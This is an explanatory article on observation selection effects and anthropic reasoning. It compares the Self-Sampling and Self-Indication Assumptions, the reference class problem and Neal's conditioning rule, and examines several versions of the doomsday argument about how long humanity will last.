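# Observation selection effects in reasoning about AI risk and the future of humanity

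## How being an observer can bias what one observes

An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because evidence can be gathered only where an observer exists to gather it. The study of these effects is called anthropic reasoning, after the "anthropic principle", a term the cosmologist Brandon Carter coined in 1974. Carter came to regret the name, since the subject concerns observers of any kind, not just humans. Many of its early questions came from cosmology, such as why the constants of nature permit life. Much of the later literature is about humanity's prospects: whether our place in history is evidence about how long history will last, whether the absence of any sign of alien civilizations is a warning about our own future, and how much our past survival should reassure us about new dangers such as advanced AI.

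Selection effects in general can be understood without philosophy. Suppose you net a hundred fish to find out the size of the smallest fish in a pond, and every one is longer than six inches. If the holes in the net are six inches wide, the catch is no evidence that the pond lacks small fish, since they would have slipped through however many there were. Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* (2002) credits this example to Arthur Eddington and adds another. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* forecast a large win for Alf Landon over Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won by a landslide. The magazine had taken the addresses for its poll mainly from telephone books and car registries, and many of Roosevelt's poorer supporters had neither a telephone nor a car. Selection can even make evidence suggest the opposite of the truth. Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* describes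 how the statistician Abraham Wald looked at where returning warplanes had bullet holes and advised putting armour on the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had failed to come back.

An observer's own existence can also act as a filter. That intelligent life evolved on Earth does not show that it evolves on a good share of Earth-like planets. Whether that share is one in two or one in a trillion, anyone who asks the question will find that intelligent life evolved on their own planet. Bostrom imagines a telepathic poll of every intelligent species in the cosmos. Each species replies that intelligent life evolved on its planet, so the pollster learns nothing from the replies about how easily it evolves. However, our existence does count against any hypothesis that makes intelligent life so improbable that it would most likely have arisen nowhere, because there would then probably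 have been no observers.

Some philosophers dispute even this. They hold that the fact to explain is that life arose on *this* planet, which is more probable if life arises easily. Bostrom thinks they have misread the problem. A related objection to the fish-net comparison is relevant to the record of past catastrophes.

### Evidence as a multiplier

To say how badly a filter spoils a piece of evidence, one needs a way of weighing evidence in the first place. The standard one is Bayes' rule, and its handiest form uses odds. If you think one hypothesis three times as probable as another, your odds are 3:1, and new evidence changes them by a single multiplication:

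odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence on the first hypothesis divided by its probability on the second. In symbols, for hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

In the pond example, one hypothesis is that no fish are small and another is that half are. With a fair net, catching a hundred large fish in a row is certain on the first hypothesis and has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰⁰ on the second. The likelihood ratio is about 10³⁰ in favor of the first, enough to outweigh almost any prior doubt about it. The coarse net catches only large fish, so the same catch is certain on both hypotheses, the ratio is 1, and the odds don't change.

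The likelihood ratio depends on the probability of getting the evidence *in the way you got it*, which is easy to forget. Crisford's *What does a 1950s maths problem mean for the future of humanity?* illustrates this with an old puzzle. Alice has two children, and the odds of two girls against one of each are initially 1:2. If you ask whether she has at least one girl, she is certain to say yes on both hypotheses, so the odds remain 1:2 and the probability of two girls is 1/3. Suppose instead you ask her to pick one of her children at random and say whether that child is a girl. A yes also tells you that she has at least one girl, but it is certain if she has two girls and only half likely if she has one of each. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, the odds become 1:1, and the probability of two girls is 1/2.

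Many of the hypotheses to which people apply this reasoning concern existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Selection effects on evidence about extinction are unusually severe, because no human will be alive afterward to observe that it happened.

### Two rules for locating oneself

Bayes' rule is hard to apply when the evidence is self-locating, meaning that it is about who, where or when you are rather than what the world is like. "I am in room 7" is an example. Applying the rule requires a probability for this evidence on each hypothesis, and it is not obvious where that probability could come from, since no random process determined which observer you would be.

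The most natural way to account for observation selection effects is the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random sample from all the actual observers in some set, called your reference class. The simplest case for SSA is a dungeon of a hundred cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* argues that a prisoner should assign 90% probability to being in a blue cell. Betting supports this, because ninety prisoners win if they all bet on blue. The companion text *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* points out that about half would lose if they all chose by tossing a coin.

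SSA does not require that anyone actually picked you at random. In "Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument", a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom treats the rule as a way of fixing certain conditional probabilities and says it involves no "time-travelling stochastic stork". The rule still applies when you already know a great deal about yourself, just as a ball drawn from an urn is still a random ball after you have read its number.

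Whole observers are too coarse a unit for questions about *when* you are. Bostrom therefore has a second version, the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, which replaces observers with observer-moments, brief stretches of one observer's experience. Under this assumption, you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter by Bostrom, gives the example of Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer ever to exist, who spends two hours in Room 1 and one hour in Room 2 and cannot remember how long he has been anywhere. At any moment he should give probability 2/3 to being in Room 1. A "moment" can last five seconds or an hour, as long as every moment has the same length.

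Under the rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in your situation they imply. The reasoning is that a world with more observers has more places in which you could have turned up. In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, Ćirković stresses that the rule holds only other things being equal. Ćirković also stresses that people who reject it are denying that your existence should shift the odds between worlds with many observers and worlds with few, which is different from preferring worlds with few.

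In practice, people who accept SIA use it together with SSA. They first weight each hypothesis by the number of observers it predicts, then reason as if they were randomly selected from those observers. Here, "SIA" refers to the whole procedure.

### Ten rooms or a thousand

The two rules give different answers when the hypotheses imply different numbers of observers. Olum (2000) works through a now-standard case in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. God tosses a fair coin. On heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a room, with the rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails, he creates a thousand people, each alone in a room, with the rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms knowing all this, but you cannot yet see its number.

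Under SSA, you begin at odds of 1:1, because the coin was fair and some people were bound to wake up either way. You then see from the door that you are in room 7. The probability of that is 1/10 if the coin fell heads, since you are then a random one of ten people, and 1/1,000 if it fell tails. The likelihood ratio is 100, so your odds become 100:1 for heads, a probability of about 99%.

Under SIA, your odds are already 100:1 for tails before you look at the door, because tails produces a hundred times as many people who wake up in a numbered room. Seeing the 7 then shifts the odds by the same factor of 100 towards heads, so you end at 1:1.

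| What you know | Odds heads : tails under SSA | Odds heads : tails under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| The set-up only | 1 : 1 | 1 : 100 |
| You are in room 7 | 100 : 1 | 1 : 1 |

So the disagreement is entirely about the starting odds and whether waking up at all was evidence, not about how much evidence the room number provides.

Olum illustrates the choice with two experiments about which nobody would disagree. Both start with a very large pool of volunteers in separate waiting rooms. In the first, the experimenter tosses a coin and picks people at random from the pool, ten on heads or a thousand on tails. If you are picked, SIA's reasoning is correct, because your chance of selection was a hundred times greater on tails. In the second, the experimenter has promised that you will take part however the coin lands, and fills the remaining places with others. You then learn nothing about the coin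 from being selected, so the SSA column is correct.

Olum argues that the original story resembles the first design, without the guarantee, because of symmetry. In the story, everyone who wakes up is in the same position and can reason in the same way. With the guarantee, one person is special, and most of the thousand on tails would have to have started from different information. Olum argues that to side with SSA, you have to suppose that God had to create you in particular but did not have to create the others.

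Bostrom resists the comparison with a pool of volunteers. A volunteer who isn't picked can find that out, but you could never have found out that you did not exist. Only actual observers ever treat themselves as samples, so the sample is drawn from actual observers rather than possible ones, and it is no coincidence that it exists. The two camps seem to disagree mainly about this, and it is hard to see what further fact could settle it.

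Frequencies appear to favour SIA. Suppose God repeats the toss a hundred times and gets about fifty heads and fifty tails. There are now a hundred people in rooms marked 7, one for each toss, and about half of them are in batches created after heads. Someone who bet on heads at 100:1 every time would be ruined. But defenders of SSA can accept this, because SSA also gives odds of nearly 1:1 in a world that contains all those batches. The 100:1 odds apply to a world with a single toss, and the philosopher John Leslie, whom Olum quotes, rejects the idea that repeated betting should settle what to believe there. Olum finds it strange that the answer should depend on whether other batches exist out of reach. Bostrom does not, because your beliefs about distant people can reasonably affect your beliefs about the coin even though those people have no effect on it.

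SSA faces a harder problem if the coin is tossed later. In this version, God first fills rooms 1 to 10, then tosses a fair coin and adds 990 more people only if it lands tails. If you are in room 7 and the coin has not yet been tossed, SSA implies that you should be 99% sure it will land heads. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, counts this kind of confidence among the main reasons for preferring SIA. Leslie is willing to accept such consequences, while Bostrom tries to avoid them through the choice of reference class.

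### Who belongs in the reference class

Olum changes the story once more. On heads, God creates ten humans. On tails, God creates ten humans in rooms 1 to 10 and 990 chimpanzees in the rest. You are a human in room 7. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, you could have been any of a thousand creatures on tails, and SSA gives the familiar 100:1 odds for heads. If they do not, you were certain to be one of ten humans either way, and the odds are 1:1. The odds therefore depend on whether chimpanzees count as observers, even though you know you are human. This is the reference class problem. SSA gives different answers for different reference classes and does not include a rule for choosing one.

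Bostrom defends his position by comparing the choice of reference class to the choice of prior odds, which also varies among reasonable people. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal replies that a prior reflects beliefs about the world, whereas a decision about who counts as "one of us" is, if anything, an ethical judgement and should have no bearing on a matter of fact. That objection seems right, though it would be much weaker if someone could show that one particular class was the correct one.

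Bostrom's later theory instead lets the reference class vary with the observer's state. In one example, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it makes two people, one with a black beard and one with a white beard, and on tails it makes only the black-bearded one. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with a mirror. Suppose you have just seen that your beard is black. If all observer-moments share one class, moments of knowing that one has a black beard make up 1/4 of the class on heads and 1/2 on tails, so the odds shift to 2:1 for tails. If those moments form their own class, the fraction is 1 on both hypotheses and the odds remain even. Bostrom argues that this split is not arbitrary, because people who have seen their beards have relevant information that people in the dark lack.

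Narrowing the reference class in the same way would remove the 100:1 result in the numbered rooms, which makes the move appealing, but SSA would then no longer dictate an answer. Nor can one keep shrinking the class until every troublesome result goes away. In a very large universe, some observers will have made any given mistaken measurement. If your class contained only people with exactly your data, all of them would have seen what you saw on every hypothesis that allows for such people, so no experiment could teach you anything. Bostrom eventually concludes, in the chapter *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, that an application of the theory is more rigorous the fewer requirements it places on how the class is defined.

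SIA avoids this dependence on the reference class. If a hypothesis implies that the class has C observers, D of whom have exactly your evidence, SIA multiplies the weight of the hypothesis by C. The sampling step then multiplies it by D/C, the chance that a random member of the class has your evidence, so C cancels and only D is left. With the chimpanzees in the class, tails gains a factor of 100 from its population and loses the same factor when you learn that you are in room 7. Without them, neither step changes the odds, so the odds are 1:1 in both cases. Neal gives the general proof, which requires only that the class include everyone who might have had your evidence.

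Neal also gives a more realistic case in which SSA's answer depends on the reference class. A sailor visits two ports, and in each a woman wants to have a child with him. He tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he will have a child with each woman, and if it lands heads, only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has not read. You are his child, you have not read the guidebook either, and you want to know whether he has another child. Your mother can work out the odds without anthropic reasoning. Her chance of having his child was 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails, so the odds are 2:1 that you have a half-sibling. It would be odd for you to disagree with her, since you know everything she knows. Yet if the reference class is the sailor's children, SSA implies that you should think the odds are even. SSA gives your mother's answer only if the reference class also includes many unrelated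 people.

### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA is troubling because its preference for populous worlds has no upper limit. Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the field to two equally plausible theories of everything, one implying that the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. A simple experiment would decide between them. A philosopher using SIA argues that the experiment is unnecessary because the fact that we exist, with no other evidence, already makes the second theory about a trillion times more likely to be true.

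The problem gets worse if the physicists run the experiment. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading them, and the result goes against the larger universe. The odds in favor of the larger universe fall from a trillion to one to a million to one, which still leaves the philosopher certain of it. Giving the more populous world a low prior does not help much either. Suppose a wheel has a one-in-a-thousand chance of creating a million people and otherwise creates one person. If you wake up, SIA puts the odds at about 1,000:1 that the wheel created a million people. And if one theory says that the universe contains infinitely many observers, SIA gives it probability one at the outset, so you could settle a question in cosmology without any astronomical evidence.

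The bias toward worlds with more observers is easy to miss in the numbered-rooms example, because learning your room number brings the odds back to even. Bostrom points out that the bias cancels only when you learn your position. We do not know our rank among all the observers in the cosmos, so for us the bias remains in full.

Nobody has a reply without drawbacks. Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories really were equally likely before anyone counted observers, but doubts that they would be. If a stranger offers to repay your dollar tenfold tomorrow, you may think there is a few per cent chance that he will. If he offers ten million dollars, you still keep your dollar, so your confidence in him must have fallen at least as fast as the sum rose. Perhaps a theory's prior odds should likewise fall in proportion to the size of the universe it posits. That would cancel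 the boost the theory gets from having more observers, and the physicists would still have reason to run their experiment. But Olum gives no independent reason to think that smaller universes are more likely. Carlsmith would consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion, because he thinks SSA has worse problems and can be similarly presumptuous. Neal gives an example of such presumption. There are about 10²¹ times as many bacteria as humans on Earth. Under SSA, with all intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that you are not a bacterium should cut the odds that bacteria are intelligent by a factor of 10²¹, and population counts are a strange basis for that conclusion, even if it is correct.

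SIA looks much more reasonable in milder cases. The astronomer Marochnik proposed that planets like ours form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy, perhaps a hundredth of it. Suppose this theory starts at even odds against the theory that they form everywhere. SIA first lowers the odds of Marochnik's theory to 1:100, because it implies far fewer observers. The discovery that the Sun lies in the zone then raises them back to 1:1. Under SSA, the odds stay at 1:1 until the discovery raises them to 100:1. Leslie thinks it absurd that a theory should make a risky prediction, turn out right, and end up no more probable than its rival.

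Neal answers that finding a species of fish in an acidic lake does not tell you whether it lives only in acidic lakes, because you have not looked in the others. Similarly, we have found ourselves in one place and have not looked elsewhere. Neal then imagines a dozen or so plasma beings living in every star, who would reason about us in the same way and arrive at SIA's even odds. Neal admits that the argument is not decisive, because if humans and star-beings all use SSA and count one another in a single reference class, they will agree on odds of 100:1.

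### Conditioning on everything except "I"

Neal proposes replacing both rules with full non-indexical conditioning, in which you update on everything you know, including all your memories, except the indexical fact that you are the one who knows it. The evidence is then that *someone* with exactly these memories exists, so the method needs no reference class.

Updating on anything less than your full evidence can give the wrong answer. Suppose researchers have recruited somewhere between 1 and 20 people for an experiment, with each number equally likely beforehand. You are one of them. Alone in a room, you toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that some participant got that sequence, 20 participants become about 7 times as likely as 1. That can't be right, because you were bound to get some sequence, and any other would have shifted your estimate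 in the same way. But you also know that the participant who got this sequence has your hair colour, went to your school and shares your taste in food. Any given participant has only a tiny chance, ε, of matching the whole description. With n participants, the chance that somebody matches is very nearly nε, so 20 participants are 20 times as likely as 1. You would reach the same answer by reasoning that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit you.

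For the numbered rooms, the rule gives the odds in the SIA column of the table. Before you see your door number, the chance that somebody with your exact memories exists is about 10ε on heads and 1,000ε on tails, so the odds are 100:1 for tails. After you see the number 7, only one room could contain a person with your memories, whichever way the coin fell, so the odds become 1:1.

Full non-indexical conditioning departs from SIA only in enormous universes. Once a universe is so large that a person with your memories is nearly certain to exist somewhere, making it larger adds almost nothing to that probability, which cannot exceed 1. An infinite universe therefore gets a very large advantage over a small one, but not an infinite advantage. Neal allows the brain one bit of memory for each of its hundred billion neurons, which gives roughly 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of memories,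 while a generous count of all the observers in the visible universe comes to about 10⁴². So unless the universe is unimaginably large, full non-indexical conditioning favours populous worlds just as SIA does, and the presumptuous philosopher can use it too. Neal thinks this preference is justified when theories differ in how densely observers fill a universe of a given size, but finds the thought experiment too fantastic to support a conclusion either way when they differ about the size of the universe itself.

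Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) try to remove this remaining bias in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They multiply Neal's term, the probability that someone with your memories exists, by the probability that a random draw from all observers would pick that person. This second term shrinks as the population grows, which cancels the advantage of crowded worlds. In the numbered rooms, the result matches the odds in the SSA column, which are 1:1 before you see the door and 100:1 for heads after.

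It also reintroduces the choice of reference class, which Brewer and colleagues argue is harmless provided the class is large enough for the question. Learning that Alice was born in Wales is evidence about the Welsh share of whatever population you choose. If you widen the population from Wales and the United States to the whole of the United Kingdom and North America, the Welsh share of the total is the British share multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain, so the two descriptions are consistent. They offer this as an intuitive case and leave the formal theory for later work. But the argument depends heavily on the class being large enough. A question about whether God made 990 chimpanzees presumably needs a class that includes chimpanzees, which yields odds of 100:1 for heads, and anyone who doubted that they could have been a chimpanzee will still doubt it.

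## What our birth rank says about how long humanity will last

The doomsday argument applies the reasoning of the numbered rooms to human history. Everyone who ever lives has a place in the order of births, like a room number in the thought experiment. We know roughly what our own places are, but not how many there will be in all. Under SSA, having an early place is evidence that the total is small, so humanity probably has less time left than we would estimate from studying wars, pandemics and asteroids.

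Brandon Carter thought of the argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. According to Ćirković, John Leslie first published it in 1989, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott published a somewhat different version in 1993. Carter and Leslie accept the conclusion. Many later writers think the argument must contain a mistake, but they disagree about where it is.

### The Carter–Leslie argument

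In its simplest form the argument has three premises.

1. Your birth rank, meaning your position in the order of all human births, is about 10¹¹.
2. The total number of humans who will ever live, N, is either 2×10¹¹ (a short future) or 2×10¹⁴ (a long one). On ordinary evidence, you give the short future a probability of 1%.
3. SSA holds, and the reference class is all humans, past, present and future. You should therefore reason as if your rank were a random draw from the numbers 1 to N.

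The figure in the first premise comes from demography. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates about 117 billion births. Its demographers admit that the calculation is partly guesswork, because no population data exist for more than 99% of the human past. Other writers use 60 or 70 billion. The difference doesn't affect the update, because under SSA every rank from 1 to N has the same probability, 1/N.

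We can now apply Bayes' rule. The probability of having your particular rank is 1/(2×10¹¹) if the future is short and 1/(2×10¹⁴) if it is long, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000 in favour of the short future. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:99 by this ratio gives 1,000:99, which raises the probability of a short future from 1% to about 91%.

| Probability of a short future before the update | After the update |
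|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

At about the current rate of 130 million births a year, humanity would last about another 640 years under the short total and about 1.5 million years under the long one. The argument therefore moves extinction within the next few centuries from unlikely to nearly certain, without using information about any particular danger.

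The argument does not depend on our being close to the end of humanity. The eight billion people alive now are nearly 7% of everyone ever born, so if humanity died out tomorrow, we would be among the last 7%, which is a little unusual but not astonishing. If the larger estimate of how many people will ever live is correct, we are among the first 0.06%.

### Gott's interval

Gott's version is based on how long something has already existed. If there is nothing special about the moment at which you observe it, there is a 95% chance that you are seeing it in the middle 95% of its life. At the start of that stretch, 2.5% of its life is over and 97.5% remains, so its future is 39 times as long as its past. At the end, the proportions are reversed, and its future is 1/39 as long as its past. Gott took our species to be 200,000 years old and concluded, with 95% confidence, that it would last at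 least 5,100 more years and at most 7.8 million.

The same method works with births. From the 70 billion births so far, Gott calculated that between 1.8 billion and 2.7 trillion people are still to come, so the present birth rate is unlikely to continue for more than 19,000 years. *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* (Bischoff, 2026) presents a one-sided version. There is a 95% chance that we are not among the first 5% of all humans, in which case the total is at most 20 times the 117 billion born so far, and we have at most 17,100 years left.

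These results are far apart because a randomly chosen human is not equally likely to have lived at every time. *The Noonday Argument* (Lacki, 2021) points out that most people in an exponentially growing population live near the end of its history. Birth rank is a better basis for the argument than date of birth because birth ranks are, by definition, spread evenly over a population.

Gott's original reasoning also differs from Carter and Leslie's in having no prior. They adjust whatever you already believed about humanity's prospects, while Gott gets an interval from the past duration alone. Lacki uses a parable to show how little such an interval means by itself. A teacher tells a student that Copernicus taught us we are not at the centre of things, so we must not be at the centre of history either. About 109 billion people have lived so far, so the teacher concludes with 95% confidence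 that the number still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion. There may be none at all, or countless trillions. This "Noonday Argument" is exactly as valid as Gott's, since both exclude 5% of the possible positions in history and differ only in which 5%. If a long future is improbable, the reason has to be the factor 1/N in the likelihood, and using that factor requires a prior.

Gott later supplied one, the "vague" prior, which gives equal probability to every factor of ten in the possible lifetime. Eastmond, in *The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds*, derives the result for births. The prior is proportional to 1/N and the likelihood is 1/N, so the posterior falls off as 1/N². If n people have been born so far, the probability that the total stays below some number M is

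P(N < M) = 1 − n/M

There is then a 90% chance that the total will be less than ten times the number born so far.

Olum has two complaints about this. The first is that nobody holds the vague prior about anything familiar. Gott liked to apply the method to the Berlin Wall, which he had seen in 1969, eight years after East Germany built it. Gott suggested cutting the prior off at 10^5,000,000 years, which spreads its probability over five million factors of ten. On that prior, a new wall had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting between one year and 100,000 years.

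Olum also objects that Gott ignores the fact that longer-lived things are more likely to be around for you to observe. Including this adds a factor proportional to the lifetime, which exactly cancels Gott's factor. Radioactive decay shows that the correction is right. An atomic nucleus that has already lasted a long time is no more likely to decay soon than a new one, but without the correction, Gott's formula would underestimate its expected life.

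Even so, many of Gott's predictions about the runs of Broadway shows came true. Olum collected the running times of shows that opened between 1970 and 1990 and found that, among those that ran longer than a few months, longer runs happened to become rarer at nearly the rate that makes Gott's answer correct. The method does worse with new shows. It gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days, but the true figure was about 78%. So Gott's success depended on how long Broadway shows tend to run, and there are no comparable statistics for civilizations.

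### Whether existing at all is evidence

The best-known reply to Carter and Leslie is SIA, which cancels the update just as it did in the numbered rooms. Because the long future contains a thousand times as many people, SIA lowers the odds of a short one from 1:99 to 1:99,000 before you consider your birth rank. Learning your rank then raises the odds back to 1:99, a probability of 1%. The philosopher Dennis Dieks first made this point in 1992.

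Ćirković, who rejects SIA, concedes that it exactly cancels the doomsday argument, so the dispute is about whether to accept SIA. The main reason not to is the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment, and Ćirković argues that someone who wants to escape the doomsday argument should find another way. Lacki adds that neither rule resembles how anyone thinks. A galactic civilization might have a population of 10²⁰, but no one starts by considering such a future 10²⁰ times as likely as extinction in 2100, then returns to even odds on learning what year it is.

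Eastmond argues that one form of the doomsday argument survives. To say that a larger population gave you a better chance of existing, you need a stock of L possible people, of whom N get to exist, so that your chance is N/L. With any ordinary prior you can choose a large enough L. Gott's vague prior extends upwards without limit, so no L is large enough, and nothing cancels the doomsday argument's factor of 1/N. But this works only for someone who knows nothing about humanity's prospects, and Olum notes that we know a good deal. We could plausibly destroy ourselves fairly soon, and if we don't, we could plausibly settle the galaxy and last a very long time. A sensible prior therefore has two peaks, unlike the vague prior, which has none.

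Besides being a relief, the cancellation is attractive because SSA on its own seems to give us strange powers. Olum imagines that a nearby star has a 90% chance of becoming a supernova, which would do great damage but leave survivors. Humanity makes a binding plan to colonize space if the supernova happens, increasing the total number of humans who ever live by a factor of, say, 1,000, and to stay at home otherwise. An explosion would now put us among the earliest humans, so under SSA the odds of one fall from 9:1 to 9:1,000, a probability of less than 1%. The same reasoning applies if the star has already exploded, or failed to, and the light has not yet reached us.

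Ćirković defends SSA here by arguing that it leads to no contradiction, since nobody can use the effect to prevent its own cause. He also says that these probabilities describe our ignorance about the star and involve no influence on it. That may make the view consistent, but I doubt it would persuade anyone to make such a plan.

### Neal's rule and the factor 1/N

Neal reaches the same 1% without SIA. Under his rule, your evidence is that someone with exactly your memories exists. Those memories include so much about your period that only someone born at about your place in history could have them. Adding trillions of later people does not make such a person more likely. The evidence therefore has the same tiny probability, ε, whether the future is short or long, so your birth rank rules out only totals smaller than itself, and the odds stay at 1:99.

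Brewer and colleagues put the factor back by multiplying Neal's existence term by their sampling term, a method they call full indexical conditioning. For a person of birth rank k, the probability of the evidence is

P(evidence | N) = ε × 1/N if N is at least k, and 0 otherwise

Here ε is the probability that the person at rank k has all your other characteristics, and 1/N is the sampling term. With the two totals above, this gives Carter and Leslie's 91%.

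Brewer and colleagues describe the effect as a mild penalty on very large totals. That description is fair if your prior is spread over many orders of magnitude, or if you have strong independent evidence about the future. Someone who starts at a million to one in favour of the long future still ends at a thousand to one. But a factor of 1,000 is not mild for someone who starts at 1%.

They restore the sampling term because of what follows without it. They imagine a woman, Alice, who has spent her whole life in a cell and wonders how often life arises on suitable planets. Suppose she begins with equal probability on every factor of ten, down to some tiny frequency. Under Neal's rule, her own existence makes her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, although she has never observed anything outside her cell. With the sampling term, she learns only that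 life is not so rare that there would probably be no observers anywhere. Neal is prepared to accept a preference for densely populated universes, so the example will not persuade him, but it does show what his way of avoiding the doomsday argument commits him to.

### Which people to count

Neal calls the doomsday argument absurd mainly because of the reference class problem. Brewer and colleagues reply that the problem comes from how one writes down the unknowns, and they treat our species as they treated the population of Wales. *Homo sapiens* is part of the genus *Homo*, so Alice's share of the genus is the species' share of it multiplied by her own share of the species. Her share of each group is 1 divided by that group's total, so she can run two doomsday arguments at once, one about each total. Her birth rank is higher in the genus than in the species, so she forecasts a larger total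 for the genus. The two forecasts don't conflict because they are about different populations.

This explains how several classes can be used consistently, but it leaves open how worried Alice should be about her own species. Suppose she is certain that the universe will contain 10¹⁵ nonhuman observers. If she counts only humans, the likelihood ratio for a short human future is 1,000, as before. If she counts everyone, it is the ratio of the two total populations, 1.2×10¹⁵ to just over 10¹⁵, or about 1.2. A prior of 1% then rises to only 1.2%. Both classes contain all of humanity, so both seem large enough for the question.

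The two calculations give different results because they treat different facts as evidence. In the wider one, Alice's being human suggests that humans are numerous, which offsets most of the effect of her early rank. The narrower one takes her being human for granted. To judge how much her rank should worry her, Alice still needs to know how many other observers there are, including whether AI minds count as observers.

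Neal notes that if the class includes all intelligent species, the argument works only if their fates are linked, so that a short future for us would mean short futures for the others too. Olum reports Bostrom's view that the argument would be canceled if there were many civilizations with different lifespans, since a random observer would probably belong to a long-lived one. Olum finds it strange that our prospects should depend on aliens too distant ever to affect us.

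### The last human alive

The factor 1/N also applies if we count people from last to first. Suppose a worldwide disaster leaves Alice as the last human alive. Her rank is then 1, and the factor penalizes hypotheses on which very many people lived before her just as it penalizes hypotheses on which very many will live after us. She should therefore shift towards thinking that few people ever lived.

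Brewer and colleagues agree that their rule implies this and say the conclusion is correct, but they think it is less troubling than it looks. Alice could hardly establish that nobody else on Earth had survived, and her own survival would be some evidence that many others had. She would also know far more about the human past than we know about the human future, so the penalty would have little effect on her beliefs.

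They compare her to someone born in Monaco who knows nothing about the populations of countries. With a flat prior, this person should think there is a 3/4 chance that Monaco has more people than the United States. Any ordinary statistical method will also sometimes mislead people who get unrepresentative data. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that the unlucky results in an ordinary experiment are usually hypothetical, whereas some people really were born in Monaco.

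Bischoff's calculation would have misled real early humans. Someone with a birth rank of one billion would have been 95% confident that no more than 20 billion people would ever live, but 117 billion already have. A defender of SSA can correctly reply that only the first 5% of all humans would make this mistake, however long history turns out to be, but that does little to help us work out whether we are among them.

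### Reasoning as if there had been a draw

No physical process, such as a lottery, assigned you your place in history. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that in such cases you may believe you are probably in a typical position, but you don't have to. This is part of its general objection to probabilities that concern only one's location, and it lists the doomsday argument among the uses of such probabilities. If the objection is right, someone who declines to update on their birth rank as the doomsday argument recommends has not made a mistake.

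Brewer and colleagues, like Bostrom, think we can assign equal probability to being each observer even if no random process decided which one we are. They imagine a professor who writes a program to draw conclusions from its user's memories. If there will be N observers, the professor cannot tell which of them is using the program.

Lacki argues that the doomsday argument works for an outside observer but not for someone reasoning about themselves. Suppose an alien picks one human at random from the whole of history and gets Alice. If there are 2×10¹⁴ humans, the draw could have come out in 2×10¹⁴ ways, each corresponding to a different detailed description of what happened in the world. Only one of these matches what the alien saw, so the alien is right to penalize theories with large totals. But when Alice thinks about herself, there is no draw. One detailed description of a long history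 contains Alice along with everyone else, and her thought "I am Alice" picks out a point of view within it without ruling out any physical events. In Lacki's framework, which he calls fine graining with auxiliary indexicals, facts about who you are therefore cannot count directly against a physical theory.

Lacki draws this line because the penalty, applied to observers of every kind, leads to solipsism. The hypothesis that you are the only observer is favored over any rival by a factor equal to the number of observers in the rival. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that solipsism fits this evidence best, though they consider the evidence weak. Lacki thinks it is far too strong. If we found signs of a civilization spread across a galaxy, the penalty against its existence could exceed 10²⁰. Fraud by the scientists would then be the better explanation, even if the chance of it were only one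 in a billion.

This is a good reason to distrust an unlimited factor of 1/N, but it does not by itself establish Lacki's alternative. In a very large universe, somebody makes every possible observation, so some assumption that we are typical seems necessary. Lacki accepts this, and uses facts about one's location as weights on different points of view.

### When the known chances apply

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, starts from what the philosopher David Lewis called the Principal Principle. For example, if you know that a coin is fair, and have no inside information about how it landed, you should be 50% confident of heads. The principle itself has nothing to do with observers, but Thomas asks what you must know about yourself for it to apply.

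Thomas imagines a world with a 1/2 chance of early doom, with 100 billion people in all, and a 1/2 chance of late doom, with 100 quadrillion. You learn that you are the 70 billionth person. According to the doomsday argument, you should be 50% confident of early doom before learning your rank, and learning it should multiply the odds of early doom by a million. Thomas thinks this applies the known chance at the wrong time. Before learning your rank, you are supposed to have no idea who you are or when you are living. Nobody has ever been in that state, and it would be odd if the ordinary link between chance and belief held only there. He thinks the link holds when you know where you are in the world, as people who toss coins normally do, so you should be 50% confident of early doom after learning your rank.

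It follows that in the earlier state of ignorance you should have favoured late doom by a million to one. SIA would give the same figure, but Thomas gets it without treating your existence as evidence. He accepts that such confidence sounds ridiculous, but the state of ignorance is so peculiar that we have few reliable intuitions about it.

A supporter of the doomsday argument could reply that a birth rank is inside information, like a glimpse of the coin. Lewis said something similar about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers wake Beauty on Monday and, if a fair coin lands tails, erase her memory and wake her again on Tuesday. Lewis held that once Beauty learns it is Monday, she should no longer be 50% confident of heads. Thomas objects that she then knows what day it is, just as she did on Sunday night, when everyone agrees that she should be 50% confident. It is hard to see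 why the known chance should apply on one day and not the other.

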